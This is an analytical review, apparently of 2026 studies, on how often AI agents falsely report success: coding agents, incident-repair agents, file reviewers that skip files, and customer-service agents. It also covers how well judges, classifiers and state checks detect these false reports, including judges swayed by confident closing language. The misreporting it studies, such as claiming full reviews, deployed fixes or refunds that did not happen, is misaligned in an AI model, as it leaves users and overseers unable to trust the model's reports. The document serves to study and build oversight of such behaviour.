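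The finite-element percentages can't be used to set an alarm, because Hamdi and colleagues examined only failures. If agents also check only general properties in 70% of their correct submissions, flagging that habit would be no better than flagging at random. FeatureARC reports test coverage for both successes and failures. Among agents on the same stage, 50.4% succeeded when their checks covered every requirement and 38.5% when they covered only some. This 12-point gap is more than twice the gap between agents whose tests passed and those whose tests failed, so what an agent tested might be a more useful signal than whether the tests passed. AI judges assigned these coverage labels too, but they agreed with a human on 89% of a sample.

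Hamdi and colleagues also gave the testing to a separate agent that could not see the code, and every submission needed its approval. Only 16 of 170 approved submissions were wrong. They did not run the same two models as single agents that test their own code, so it is unclear how much of the low error rate was due to the separate tester.

An agent can also run a sound check too early. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) had agents repair faults in running applications, such as a business system or a chat service. In a stress test, they altered one task so that an outside process restored a database fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. One agent configuration attempted this version 17 times and reported the fault fixed in 11, each time after a test write that happened to succeed before the fault returned. On the unaltered task, it repaired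 the fault and reported this correctly in all 17 attempts.

That task was artificial, and Fu and colleagues present it as a test of their grading, which rejected all 11 false reports. But the same weakness appears in the main benchmark of 3,000 attempts. In 782 failed attempts, the repair was working when the agent declared it finished but failed after a restart or the next event that triggered the fault. The benchmark's check therefore restarts the affected service or repeats the trigger, and monitors live traffic for three minutes after the agent stops.

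Agents also stopped early on tasks with several faults, making only some of the necessary repairs in 595 attempts. They declared 549 of these attempts complete, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

### Asking another model, or getting one bit from outside

If agents can't rely on their own tests, a second model could review their work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested this in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, as part of a larger experiment on chains of 20 requests to change a program. The agent starts each request in a new conversation, with the code left by the previous request. As in FeatureARC, agents submitted work once their own tests passed, and passing those tests barely lowered the chance of an error.

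In the review experiment, ten models each judged 2,180 finished implementations. Every wrong implementation had a correct counterpart by the same agent for the same request, so a reviewer could not score well by recognising hard requests or weak agents. Reviewers were right 53% of the time. Seven were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

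No reviewer's detection rate was more than 15 percentage points above its false alarm rate. So a strict reviewer that flags half of the correct work would catch at most 65% of the errors. If 75% of requests succeed, at most about 30% of its flags would point to real errors, compared with 25% for flagging at random.

Kaddour and colleagues asked for a probability and found slightly better discrimination, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.64 after a run. But their reviewers judged patches for many different tasks, so some of that success may have come from recognising hard tasks, which the pairing in BOBA rules out.

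An accurate check helps much more, even if it gives no details. Cuadron and Gupta used the hidden tests to tell the agent "verification failed" after each failed request and gave it one attempt at a repair. Across the ten models, the share of chains that ended with every hidden test passing rose from 51% to 59%. However, the extra repairs also broke working code in some chains and added between 47 and 294 model calls per chain.

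They then added false alarms by rejecting correct submissions at random. About 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds left the work correct. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most two points, but rejecting half of them erased most of the gain from the messages. The strict reviewers reject correct work about half the time and, unlike the hidden tests, also miss many errors, so using them in this way would probably achieve very little.

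A missed error does more harm in a chain of requests than in a single task, because later work depends on it. After one unnoticed error, the next request failed 18 percentage points more often on average. Requests that follow an error tend to be harder anyway, so Cuadron and Gupta also ran the same requests on the original developers' code. The requests still failed 9 to 19 points less often on that code.

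### Comparing a work report with the record

An agent can fail a task and still report the result accurately. In Incident-Arena's impossible repair, six attempts failed and the agent correctly reported that the fault remained. An agent can also do useful work and misdescribe it. One created four new to-do files correctly, then reported 14 pending items when there were ten. In each of the 918 FeatureARC attempts where the agent's tests passed and the hidden ones failed, the agent could have truthfully reported that all its tests passed, but it would have been wrong to claim that the feature worked.

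In the last two examples, someone has to compare the report with the agent's records to find the miscounted files, and run the hidden tests to find the broken features. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared reports with records in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, using SWE-chat, a public collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They sampled 500 sessions and took one suitable report from each where possible, for a total of 435. One researcher checked the claims in each report against the preceding conversation and tool output, and another verified the labels.

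The researchers counted a claim as faithful if the records fully supported it, including the conditions and program version it applied to. They counted it as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or it clearly went beyond them. A missing test was not enough to make a claim unfaithful, and the researchers left a claim undecided if the evidence was missing.

Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. Most unfaithful claims probably exaggerate real work rather than invent it. In a separate collection of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong, 69.3% overstated what real work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the developer's pull request had not changed. Another reported that a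 fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version.

Sorting out such a claim took a median of three further messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent time (the means were 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes). This gives a rough idea of M, the harm from a miss in the earlier formula, but only for errors that a user noticed, and unnoticed errors could do far more harm.

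### Automating the comparison

Yang and colleagues used the patterns in the admitted errors to build FaithDetector, a checking procedure that runs on GPT-6 Astra. It receives only the report and the trajectory that preceded it. It picks out the claims that the records could confirm or contradict, looks for evidence, and labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, with an excerpt and a reason. Guided by the patterns, it checks, for example, whether a test result belongs to the version named in the report.

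For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The table covers 2,356 claims from 409 reports. Its detection and false alarm rates are shares of unfaithful and faithful claims, respectively, instead of failed and successful attempts.

| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 87.0% | 59.7% |
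| False alarm rate | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| Precision | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

F1 is an average of precision and detection rate that is low if either is low, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector's advantage is 12.6 points, with a 95% interval of 9.7 to 15.5. FaithDetector raised about 42 false alarms and missed about 63 unfaithful claims, while the plain prompt raised about 78 false alarms and missed about 195 unfaithful claims.

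FaithDetector is by far the best alarm so far in these cases, partly because its task is easier. It only has to judge whether the evidence in front of it supports a sentence, not whether code will work. Unfaithful claims were also fairly common in the test, at about 20% of the total based on the published rates. If agents improved until only 2% were unfaithful, precision would fall from 91% to about 44% at the same detection and false alarm rates.

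The test does not show whether the list of patterns made the difference, because FaithDetector also had a fixed procedure and answer format that the plain prompt lacked. The test also leaves out claims that the researchers never extracted from a report, so the real detection rate could be lower. Whether some flags count as false alarms depends on how strict the reader is. For example, FaithDetector flagged a claim that an installation had created a certain file, because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim because the installation command normally creates that file.

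FaithDetector gives only a yes or no for each claim, but a user could set a threshold on the number of flagged claims per report. By the researchers' labels, 162 of the 435 reports (37%) would need attention at a threshold of at least one unfaithful claim, 100 at two and 57 at three. Severity would often be a better guide than number. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research lab Transluce built judges for serious cases and found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. This is compatible with the 37% figure, which includes reports with a single small error.

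### Reviews of files that the agent never opened

Some claims are simple enough to check without a model's judgement. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files, with tasks such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted into each model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. The researchers did not encourage cheating in their prompts, and they asked the agent to report how it had scoped the review.

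A program then searched the agent's tool output in the log for lines that occur in only one of the files, and counted a file as opened if at least one such line appeared. This standard is generous, since an agent could get credit for a file after reading one line. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%.

An AI judge sorted the 774 incomplete reviews by what the agent had disclosed, using each review's final report and list of unopened files. The table shows four of the twelve models.

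| | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| All twelve models | 774 | 409 | 213 | 152 |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falsely claims a full review or does not mention the gap. By this definition, 622 of the 774 reports (80.4%) were misleading. Grok 4.6 made few false claims, but its reports on 62 of 82 incomplete reviews were misleading, mostly because they did not mention the gap. A method that checks only the claims in a report, as FaithDetector does, could miss most of these.

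The reports gave little indication of which reviews were complete. Assuming that no agent that opened every file reported a gap, 988 reports mentioned no gap, and only 366 of those (37%) came from complete reviews.

The researchers had planted one to four defects in each set of files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. The researchers didn't control which agents skipped files, so this doesn't prove that opening the remaining files would have revealed the missed defects, but that is the most natural explanation.

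The divergence score here could be the share of files the agent claims to have reviewed minus the share it opened, with any score above zero raising an alarm. A program can calculate the share opened from the log with little computation. The score would miss careless reading, because a file counts as opened even if the agent reads only one line. It would also raise false alarms if the program read only the main agent's log, since agents often hand files to subagents, which are further copies of a model that work on part of the task. Smyth and colleagues had to collect the subagents' records separately for this reason. In a further experiment, agents required to use subagents opened more files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

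AI companies run such tests themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards, or technical reports, that it publishes with its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. A company's figure and an outside one can differ widely even if the model behaves the same way, because the result depends on which runs the denominator includes. In the file reviews, Claude Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40% of all its runs, but in 75% of the runs where it had something to disclose.

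## Service agents that report success when the database shows failure

Customer-service agents change bookings, cancel orders and issue refunds, and each action leaves a record that a program can check. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani used such records to measure how often agents falsely claim success. The paper also compares two alarms for these claims. One uses a language model to read the transcript, and the other counts the words in it.

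Most of the data comes from a public leaderboard for *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 279 tasks set at an airline, a shop and a phone company. A second language model plays the customer, and a program checks the result when the conversation ends. Advani collected 9,876 attempts, about 35 per task, by agents from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents succeeded in 8,146 attempts and failed in 1,730.

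### Sorting the failures by their last message

A program searched the agent's last message in each failed attempt for phrases that suggest completion ("successfully", "has been", "all set") and phrases that suggest failure or a hand-off ("I cannot", "transferred to a human", "shall I proceed"). It counted the attempt as a false success if only completion phrases appeared, and as an honest failure if only phrases of the second kind appeared. It classified messages with both or neither as ambiguous.

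| Domain | Attempts | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The last three columns are shares of failures. To check the labels, a person classified 100 false successes and 100 honest failures without seeing the program's labels, and agreed with them on 183 of the 200. In 11 of the 17 disagreements, the person thought the message was ambiguous. The check left out the failures that the program had labeled ambiguous, which are probably the hardest to classify. If all of those were false successes, the overall share would be 56% instead of 36%.

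The phrases show that an agent claimed success in a failed attempt, but the claim may still be literally true. For example, an agent that cancels a booking against the airline's policy fails the task, so its message that the booking "has been cancelled" counts as a false success even though it is accurate. The case is similar for the coding agents whose own tests passed even though the features were broken.

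Some of the failures may also be grading errors. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in the original version of the benchmark. In nine of them, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's own policy. *SABER* (2025) found problems in the retail tasks too. In one, a customer with several cards asks to pay "with the credit card". Barres and colleagues revised the tasks for the version that Advani used, but Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, later corrected more of the expected actions in *𝜏³-Bench*. In a manual check, Barres and colleagues also found that the simulated customer's errors prevented success in 13% of airline conversations and 12% of retail ones.

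Someone who reads "your refund has been processed" needs to know how often such messages are wrong, which the 36% in the table doesn't measure. If every successful attempt ended with a claim of success, 616 of 8,762 claims (7%) were false. The rate was 11% for the airline, 12% for retail and 0.4% for telecom. If a claim of success counts as a confidence of 1, the agents were overconfident by about seven percentage points on these attempts.

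False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but its reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

### Why telecom customers rarely hear a false claim

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer has 30 tools for operating a phone, such as turning off airplane mode or reading the status bar. The customer may be instructed to consider the problem solved only when the phone shows a signal, so an agent that announces a repair too early is likely to hear that the phone still doesn't work. Airline and retail customers can't see the company's records, so they can't check the agent's claims.

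This could well be why only 15 of the 442 telecom failures were false successes, as Advani hypothesizes. But the domains differ in other ways. A program generated the telecom tasks and grades them only on the final state of the phone and account. The simulated customer also makes fewer ruinous errors in telecom, where they occur in 6% of conversations.

The phrase lists may also miss false claims in telecom. In a sample conversation published by Barres and colleagues, the agent ends by saying it is glad to hear that reseating the SIM card worked. This matches neither list, so a false success worded this way would count as ambiguous. But missed claims can't explain the whole difference, because the telecom share would still be only about 21% even if every ambiguous failure were a false success. A cleaner test would let airline customers see their bookings and keep everything else the same.

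### Language models as judges

Advani asked five language models whether the agent had completed the task and how confident they were. The test set contained about 95 false successes and 105 real ones. The table shows the AUROC for three of the six ways of asking.

| Judge | Full transcript | Last message removed | Task specification added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
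| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | not tested |

No judge scored above 0.64 under any condition. Neither a checklist of things to verify nor instructions to go through the conversation turn by turn helped much. Sonnet scored 0.63 even with the task specification, which listed the expected actions. Label errors probably lowered these scores but can't explain them, because a perfect judge would score 0.64 only if about 72% of the cases labeled false successes were really successes.

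Advani argues that confident closing language sways the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges rated the likelihood of failure 0.27 to 0.36 higher for honest failures than for false successes. This is weak evidence, since an agent that admits failure tells the judge the answer. In a small but more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote the last message of failed attempts, replacing an admission of failure with a confident claim of success and leaving all the actions unchanged. GPT-4o and Sonnet, as judges, each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases.

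Removing the last message improved four of the five judges, mostly by a few hundredths, so its wording probably accounts for only part of the problem. The judges may have trouble detecting a missing or incorrect database change in a long conversation that otherwise looks normal. These models are also old, and the robot monitors discussed later include judges that catch false claims.

### Counting words

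The other alarm ignores the meaning of the conversation. It represents each transcript by its words and pairs of adjacent words, using a standard weighting called TF-IDF. If a term appears n times in a transcript and in d of the N transcripts in the collection, its weight before the final rescaling is

(1 + ln n) × (1 + ln((1 + N) / (1 + d)))

A term that appears twice in a transcript has a weight of about 9.5 if only 1% of transcripts contain it, and about 1.7 if all of them do. A linear classifier then learns from past attempts how strongly each term is associated with a false success, adds up the evidence and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Advani also tried XGBoost, which combines 300 small decision trees, and DeBERTa, a neural network with 184 million parameters. All three learned to separate false successes from real ones.

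| Test attempts (AUROC) | Linear | XGBoost | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| From a model family not used in training | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| On tasks not used in training | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Trained on airline and tested on retail, or the reverse | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

In the first two tests, the classifier has already seen other attempts at the same tasks, so it can learn which tasks tend to fail. The third test is a better indication of how it would perform on new tasks.

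Even there, the mix of domains may be helping the classifier. Telecom supplies 44% of the real successes but only 2% of the false ones. A rule that recognised only phone vocabulary and treated every telecom attempt as safe would have an AUROC of 0.71. The paper does not report this figure, which is calculated from its counts and assumes that the unseen tasks have the same mix. Recognising telecom does not help separate real from false successes within retail, which may partly explain why scores fall to 0.70 or below in a new domain.

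The labels create another risk. Every false success contains one of the completion phrases by definition, but a real success may not, so a classifier could score well just by learning to detect those phrases. When Advani removed the 30 most influential terms, the AUROC barely changed (0.940 to 0.939). Training on everything except the last message gave an AUROC of 0.924. These results make it unlikely that the classifier simply relearned the phrase lists, but neither check removes all the words that identify a domain or a task.

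The linear classifier recovered to 0.79 when trained with 50 labelled false successes and 50 contrasting attempts from the new domain, and to 0.83 with 100 of each. XGBoost got worse with the added examples, falling to 0.54 or below. About one airline attempt in ten is a false success, so finding 50 to 100 of them requires checking the outcomes of roughly 500 to 1,000 attempts. The airline domain also has only 50 tasks, so the added examples and the test attempts almost certainly shared many of them, and part of the recovery may come from the classifier recognising those tasks. This might also help a company with a steady flow of similar requests, but not when it launches a new kind of service.

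The classifier also needs retraining as agents change. It scored between 0.68 and 0.73 when trained on conversations from 2024 models and tested on those from the newer models.

In the rewriting experiment, all 50 rewritten attempts were false successes, because they had failed and now claimed to have succeeded. XGBoost gave 10 of them a score above 0.5, so it correctly flagged those 10 and missed the other 40. Advani instead treats the 10 changes as a sign that the detector is easy to mislead.

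### How many attempts to flag

When an agent says "done", its divergence score is 1 − (1 − q) = q, where q is the detector's estimated probability that the success is false. Training gave extra weight to the rare false successes, so q isn't a calibrated probability. Advani therefore sets the threshold by rank, and a reviewer reads the highest-scoring attempts, up to a fixed share of the total.

The table gives the published rates for XGBoost and the counts they imply for 1,000 attempts, 70 of which are false successes. As before, a miss costs $40 and a false alarm costs $10.

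| Share flagged | Detection rate | Precision | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 0 | 70 | 0 | $2,800 |
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 36 | 34 | 14 | $1,500 |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 50 | 20 | 50 | $1,300 |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 62 | 8 | 138 | $1,700 |

Flagging 10% costs the least at these prices. Flagging 20% catches 12 more false successes but adds 88 false alarms, so it saves money only if a miss costs more than about seven times as much as a false alarm.

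The figure of 70 per 1,000 follows from the published rates. The false successes caught, as a share of all attempts, can be written in two ways:

share flagged × precision = prevalence × detection rate

In the 10% row, prevalence is therefore 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or 6.9%. The other rows give 7.1% and 7.0%, consistent with the 616 false successes among 8,762 attempts (7.0%).

Flagging a fixed share of attempts suits a team with a fixed amount of review time, but the alarm keeps flagging attempts even when almost nothing is wrong. If it flagged 10% of the telecom attempts, where 0.4% of claims are false, at most 4% of the flags could be right.

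The triage figures also look too high for new tasks. If the scores of real and false successes follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC of 0.94 for randomly selected attempts gives detection rates of 51%, 72% and 88% at the three settings, almost exactly the published rates. For unseen tasks, the AUROC is 0.83. Under the same assumption, flagging 10% would then catch only about 46% of false successes, and two thirds of the flags would be wrong. This is an inference from the shape of the results, but performance on new tasks would probably be closer to the lower figures.

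### An uneven comparison with the judges

According to Advani, the detector finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. The judge's published rates are:

| Share flagged | Detection rate | Precision | Implied prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 56% | 47% |
| 10% | 13% | 58% | 45% |
| 20% | 25% | 55% | 44% |

The last column, calculated with the same formula as before, implies that nearly half the attempts in the judge's test were false successes. This matches the set of about 95 false and 105 real successes. In such a set, a perfect judge that flagged 10% of attempts could catch only 21% of the false successes. The detector's rates come from a mix with 7% false successes, where flagging 10% of attempts could catch them all. Based on the paper's tables, the two sets of rates almost certainly come from different mixes, though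 the paper doesn't mention this.

The size of the correction depends on the share of false successes used for both the detector and the judge. On the judges' test set, the detector could catch at most 1.6 times as many false successes as the judge when each flags 10% of cases. If 7% of cases are false successes, the judge's rates suggest that it would catch about 15% of them when flagging 10% of cases, and only about 10% of its flags would be correct. The detector catches an estimated 46% on unseen tasks, about three times the judge's share.

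AUROC doesn't depend on the mix. On the shared test set, Advani reports an AUROC of 0.834 for the detector and 0.640 for the best judge. This gap is the best evidence that the detector outperforms these judges, although Advani doesn't say whether the detector had trained on other attempts at the same tasks. Averaging the two scores, with 75% of the weight on the detector, raised the AUROC to 0.855, so the judge adds a little information. The detector's advantage also depends on labels from the domain where it is used. Without them, the classifiers score 0.66 to 0.70, hardly better than the best judge, which needs no training.

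The comparison on AppWorld has a different problem. AppWorld is a benchmark of simulated personal apps for shopping, payments and similar tasks, and agents write "success" or "fail" in a status field when they finish. Advani studied 1,879 failed attempts by older models such as GPT-4o. The agent had written "success" in 1,425 of them and "fail" in the other 454. Judges saw the list of actions from 100 attempts of each kind and had to decide whether the agent had completed its task.

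The correct answer was "no" for all 200. A perfect judge that was equally sure every time would have an AUROC of 0.5, so the judges' best score of 0.54 doesn't show that they failed to recognise failures. The detector's 0.95 on unseen tasks means it could predict from the actions whether the agent had written "success" or "fail", which the status field already records. This too is an inference from the paper's description of its test.

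A useful test would have tried to separate real successes from false ones using only the attempts marked "success". An appendix shows that the same two agent designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, so 71% of those claims were false. The comparison left out the 589 that were true. The agents' reports of failure were much more reliable, since all 454 attempts marked "fail" had failed.

### Looking at the records

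Some false claims can be detected from the log alone, without a judge or a trained classifier, because it shows that the agent never took the action it claimed. In *Empty Commitments* (2026), assistants had a tool for saving users' preferences, but in 10.4% of replies they claimed to have saved a preference when they had not used the tool. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of telephone agents, describes an agent that told a caller it had cancelled a pending card replacement and ordered a new one. The log contained a single replacement request and no cancellation.

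A matching log entry still doesn't prove success. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) list several ways a tool's reply can differ from what happened. For example, a request may time out after the server has carried it out, or return a success code when only part of the change went through. They added a program that checks the actual state before an agent tries again. In simulated tests, this greatly reduced duplicate actions and had little effect on the share of tasks completed.

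In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) compared several checks on a live data service that stores files at different sites. Agents running seven models had to copy a file to a named site within 30 seconds. They missed the deadline in 23 of 56 attempts but reported 21 of those as done. The agent had looked at the system before 20 of the 21 false reports. In six cases it saw that the file wasn't there and reported success anyway, and in five it took a submitted transfer job as proof that the file had arrived.

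A newer judge, Claude Sonnet 5, read the transcripts and accepted none of the 23 failed attempts, even when the agent confidently reported success. But it also did not accept 20 of the 33 successful ones, a false alarm rate of 61%. A program that checked for the file once, when the agent reported, made one error in 56 attempts. A single check was much less reliable when the task was to delete a file from every site, accepting 9 of the 16 failed attempts.

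Orzechowski and colleagues therefore had a program check every three seconds, until the deadline, whether the file was in place, and hold back the agent's report unless it was. If the file was missing, the program could wait or have the agent try again. They ran 112 copying attempts this way. In half of them, a deliberate delay made the original deadline impossible to meet. The program eventually accepted 109 attempts, and later checks contradicted none of them. It marked the other three as unverified.

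For the two models with billing data, this raised model costs by 5% to 17%. The main expense may be having someone write down in advance what counts as success for each kind of task. The guarantee covers only those written criteria. The copying check compared file sizes, so it would have accepted a corrupted file of the right length.

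## Estimating success from token probabilities and internal states

A refund or a copied file leaves a record that a program can check. Many tasks leave no such record, so researchers have looked for evidence of success in the model's own computation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it calculates a probability for every token it could write next. A finished trajectory therefore comes with thousands of probabilities that take almost no extra computation to obtain. These probabilities describe the text rather than the task's outcome, and a model can assign a probability near 1 to the next word in a false sentence. Estimating success from them requires a rule for combining them across many steps and a set of past attempts with known outcomes.

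### From single steps to a whole task

Suppose a task has ten independent steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time. All ten succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so an agent could be perfectly calibrated at every step and still fail about four tasks in ten.

Multiplying the steps' success probabilities gives the task's chance of success only if the steps are independent. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step task in which each step succeeds half the time. The product is 25%, but the true chance of success is 50% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and zero if one succeeds exactly when the other fails. For ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the true chance can range from 50%, if no two steps ever fail in the same attempt, to 95%, if all ten always fail together.

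The exact calculation multiplies together each step's probability of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. These probabilities are hard to estimate for late steps because few attempts reach them without an error. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, Lin and colleagues found that success at a step tended to go with success at earlier ones, so multiplying the steps' separate success probabilities gave too low an estimate beyond the first few steps. Even the exact calculation assumes that one failed step ruins the task, but agents often retry a failed command and recover.

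### The last, average or lowest confidence

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) compared three simpler rules. The table applies them to an agent whose confidence is 0.40 in the third of its ten steps and 0.95 in the other nine.

| Rule | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.95 | An early error that the agent never noticed |
| Average | 0.895 | One serious doubt among many routine steps |
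| Lowest | 0.40 | How many steps were doubtful, and whether the agent later resolved the doubt |

One study tested three ways to score a run from the confidence an agent stated at each step, using the last value, the average or the lowest. The tests covered 140 ALFWorld games and 140 tasks in a simulated online shop. For a basic agent, the last step's confidence separated successes from failures best, with an AUROC in ALFWorld of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for the average and 0.67 for the lowest. The order was the same in the shop. But the lowest confidence was better calibrated in ALFWorld, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.26, compared with 0.31 for the last step. The lowest confidence in a run can never exceed the last or the average, so it will usually look better calibrated when an agent is overconfident, even if it ranks attempts worse.

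The last step probably did well partly because ALFWorld makes failure easy to see. An agent that has put the apple in the fridge can read text confirming it, and one still searching near the 50-step limit has clear evidence that it hasn't finished. Few of the coding and customer-service agents in earlier cases had such clear evidence when they stopped.

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues also used step confidence as an alarm. When confidence fell below a threshold, the agent reconsidered the step before acting. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 in ALFWorld increased the share of steps reconsidered from 35% to 77% and the success rate from 87.1% to 92.1%, or seven more games out of 140. At 0.95, the agent reconsidered 83% of its steps and did slightly worse. In a separate comparison with the basic agent, the system won 20 games that the basic agent lost, and lost five that the basic agent won.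 In some of those five, the system reconsidered a correct action and abandoned it.

Reconsidering often raised the agent's confidence more in failed attempts than in successful ones, because it sometimes found a convincing argument for a bad plan. A threshold based on initial confidence may therefore not suit revised confidence.

### Forty-eight features and a weighted sum

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) introduces Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which summarizes a trajectory using 48 features in four families, all calculated from the token probabilities at each step. HTC uses past outcomes to decide how much weight to give each feature.

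| Family | Features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | Average probability of the most likely token in the last step, minus the same average in the first |
| Position | 14 | That average in the last step alone |
| Stability | 10 | Spread of the token values within a step (standard deviation divided by mean), averaged over all steps |
| Structure | 5 | Number of steps, divided by ten |

A logistic regression then turns the features x₁ to x₄₈ into a confidence:

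confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b))

This is the S-shaped curve of Platt scaling with 48 inputs instead of one. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

average loss + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₈|)

The loss for each past attempt is −ln of the probability the formula assigned to the actual outcome, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. The second term penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. Without it, 48 weights could easily overfit the roughly 500 attempts available for each benchmark. A second version of HTC penalises squared weights and keeps all the features.

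Some of the features may have little to do with doubt. The average "entropy" of a step appeared most often among the five largest weights. If the token values are ordinary probabilities, this measure depends mostly on the step's length. In a step of 100 tokens that all have probability 1, the entropy is 4.61. Halving the probability of 50 of them lowers it to 4.55, while doubling the length of the step raises it to 5.30. Length can still help to predict failure, since agents may write more on harder questions, but high "entropy" doesn't mean that the model was unsure of its words.

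### How much of the improvement is the base rate

The main tests include 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, with the multiple-choice options removed, and 500 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent could write code and use tools such as web search. The table compares the feature-dropping version of HTC with the agent's stated confidence and with the average token probability in its last step, before and after temperature scaling.

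| | GPQA: ECE | GPQA: Brier | GPQA: AUROC | Last Exam: ECE | Last Exam: Brier | Last Exam: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.454 | 0.523 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
| Last-step probability | 0.424 | 0.413 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.561 | 0.604 |
| The same, temperature-scaled | 0.139 | 0.258 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.278 | 0.628 |
| HTC | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |

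On Humanity's Last Exam, HTC reduced ECE from 0.656 to 0.031, but AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. Almost all of the calibration gain comes from learning that the agent usually fails. With good calibration and such weak discrimination, HTC's Brier score of 0.090 implies a success rate of about 10%. Assigning 10% confidence to every answer would give about the same score.

One wrong answer, about the tuning of a German folk song, had a last-step confidence of 0.973, which HTC reduced to 0.052. But HTC must give most answers on this exam a confidence near 0.10, including many correct ones, so the low score doesn't show that it singled out this error.

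Temperature scaling did badly here because it can't lower confidences above 0.5 enough to match a low success rate. It divides the log-odds, ln(c / (1 − c)), by a constant T, so a confidence that starts above 0.5 never falls below it, however large T is. If every answer had a confidence of 0.5 and 10% were right, ECE would be 0.40, close to the 0.436 in the table. Platt scaling can lower all the confidences, so it would have been a fairer comparison.

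The results on GPQA are better evidence for HTC. Temperature scaling came close to HTC on ECE, but HTC's AUROC of 0.706 was about 0.1 higher than that of either simple signal, so the features do help identify failures there.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu also trained the calibrator on MMLU-Pro, a much easier exam, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam. AUROC was 0.645, the same as with direct training, but ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.504 because the calibrator had learned the wrong base rate. When they trained it on Humanity's Last Exam and applied it to MMLU-Pro, ECE rose from 0.059 to 0.690.

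Training on several benchmarks at once only partly helps. A general calibrator trained on seven benchmarks had an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants, compared with 0.142 for one trained on GAIA itself. But its AUROC was lower (0.647 against 0.686), and its Brier score of 0.245 was barely better than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. Testing on mixed benchmarks can also make a method look better than it is. AUROC on the seven combined was 0.843, higher than on any one of them, probably because recognising that a question comes from Humanity's Last Exam is almost enough to predict failure.

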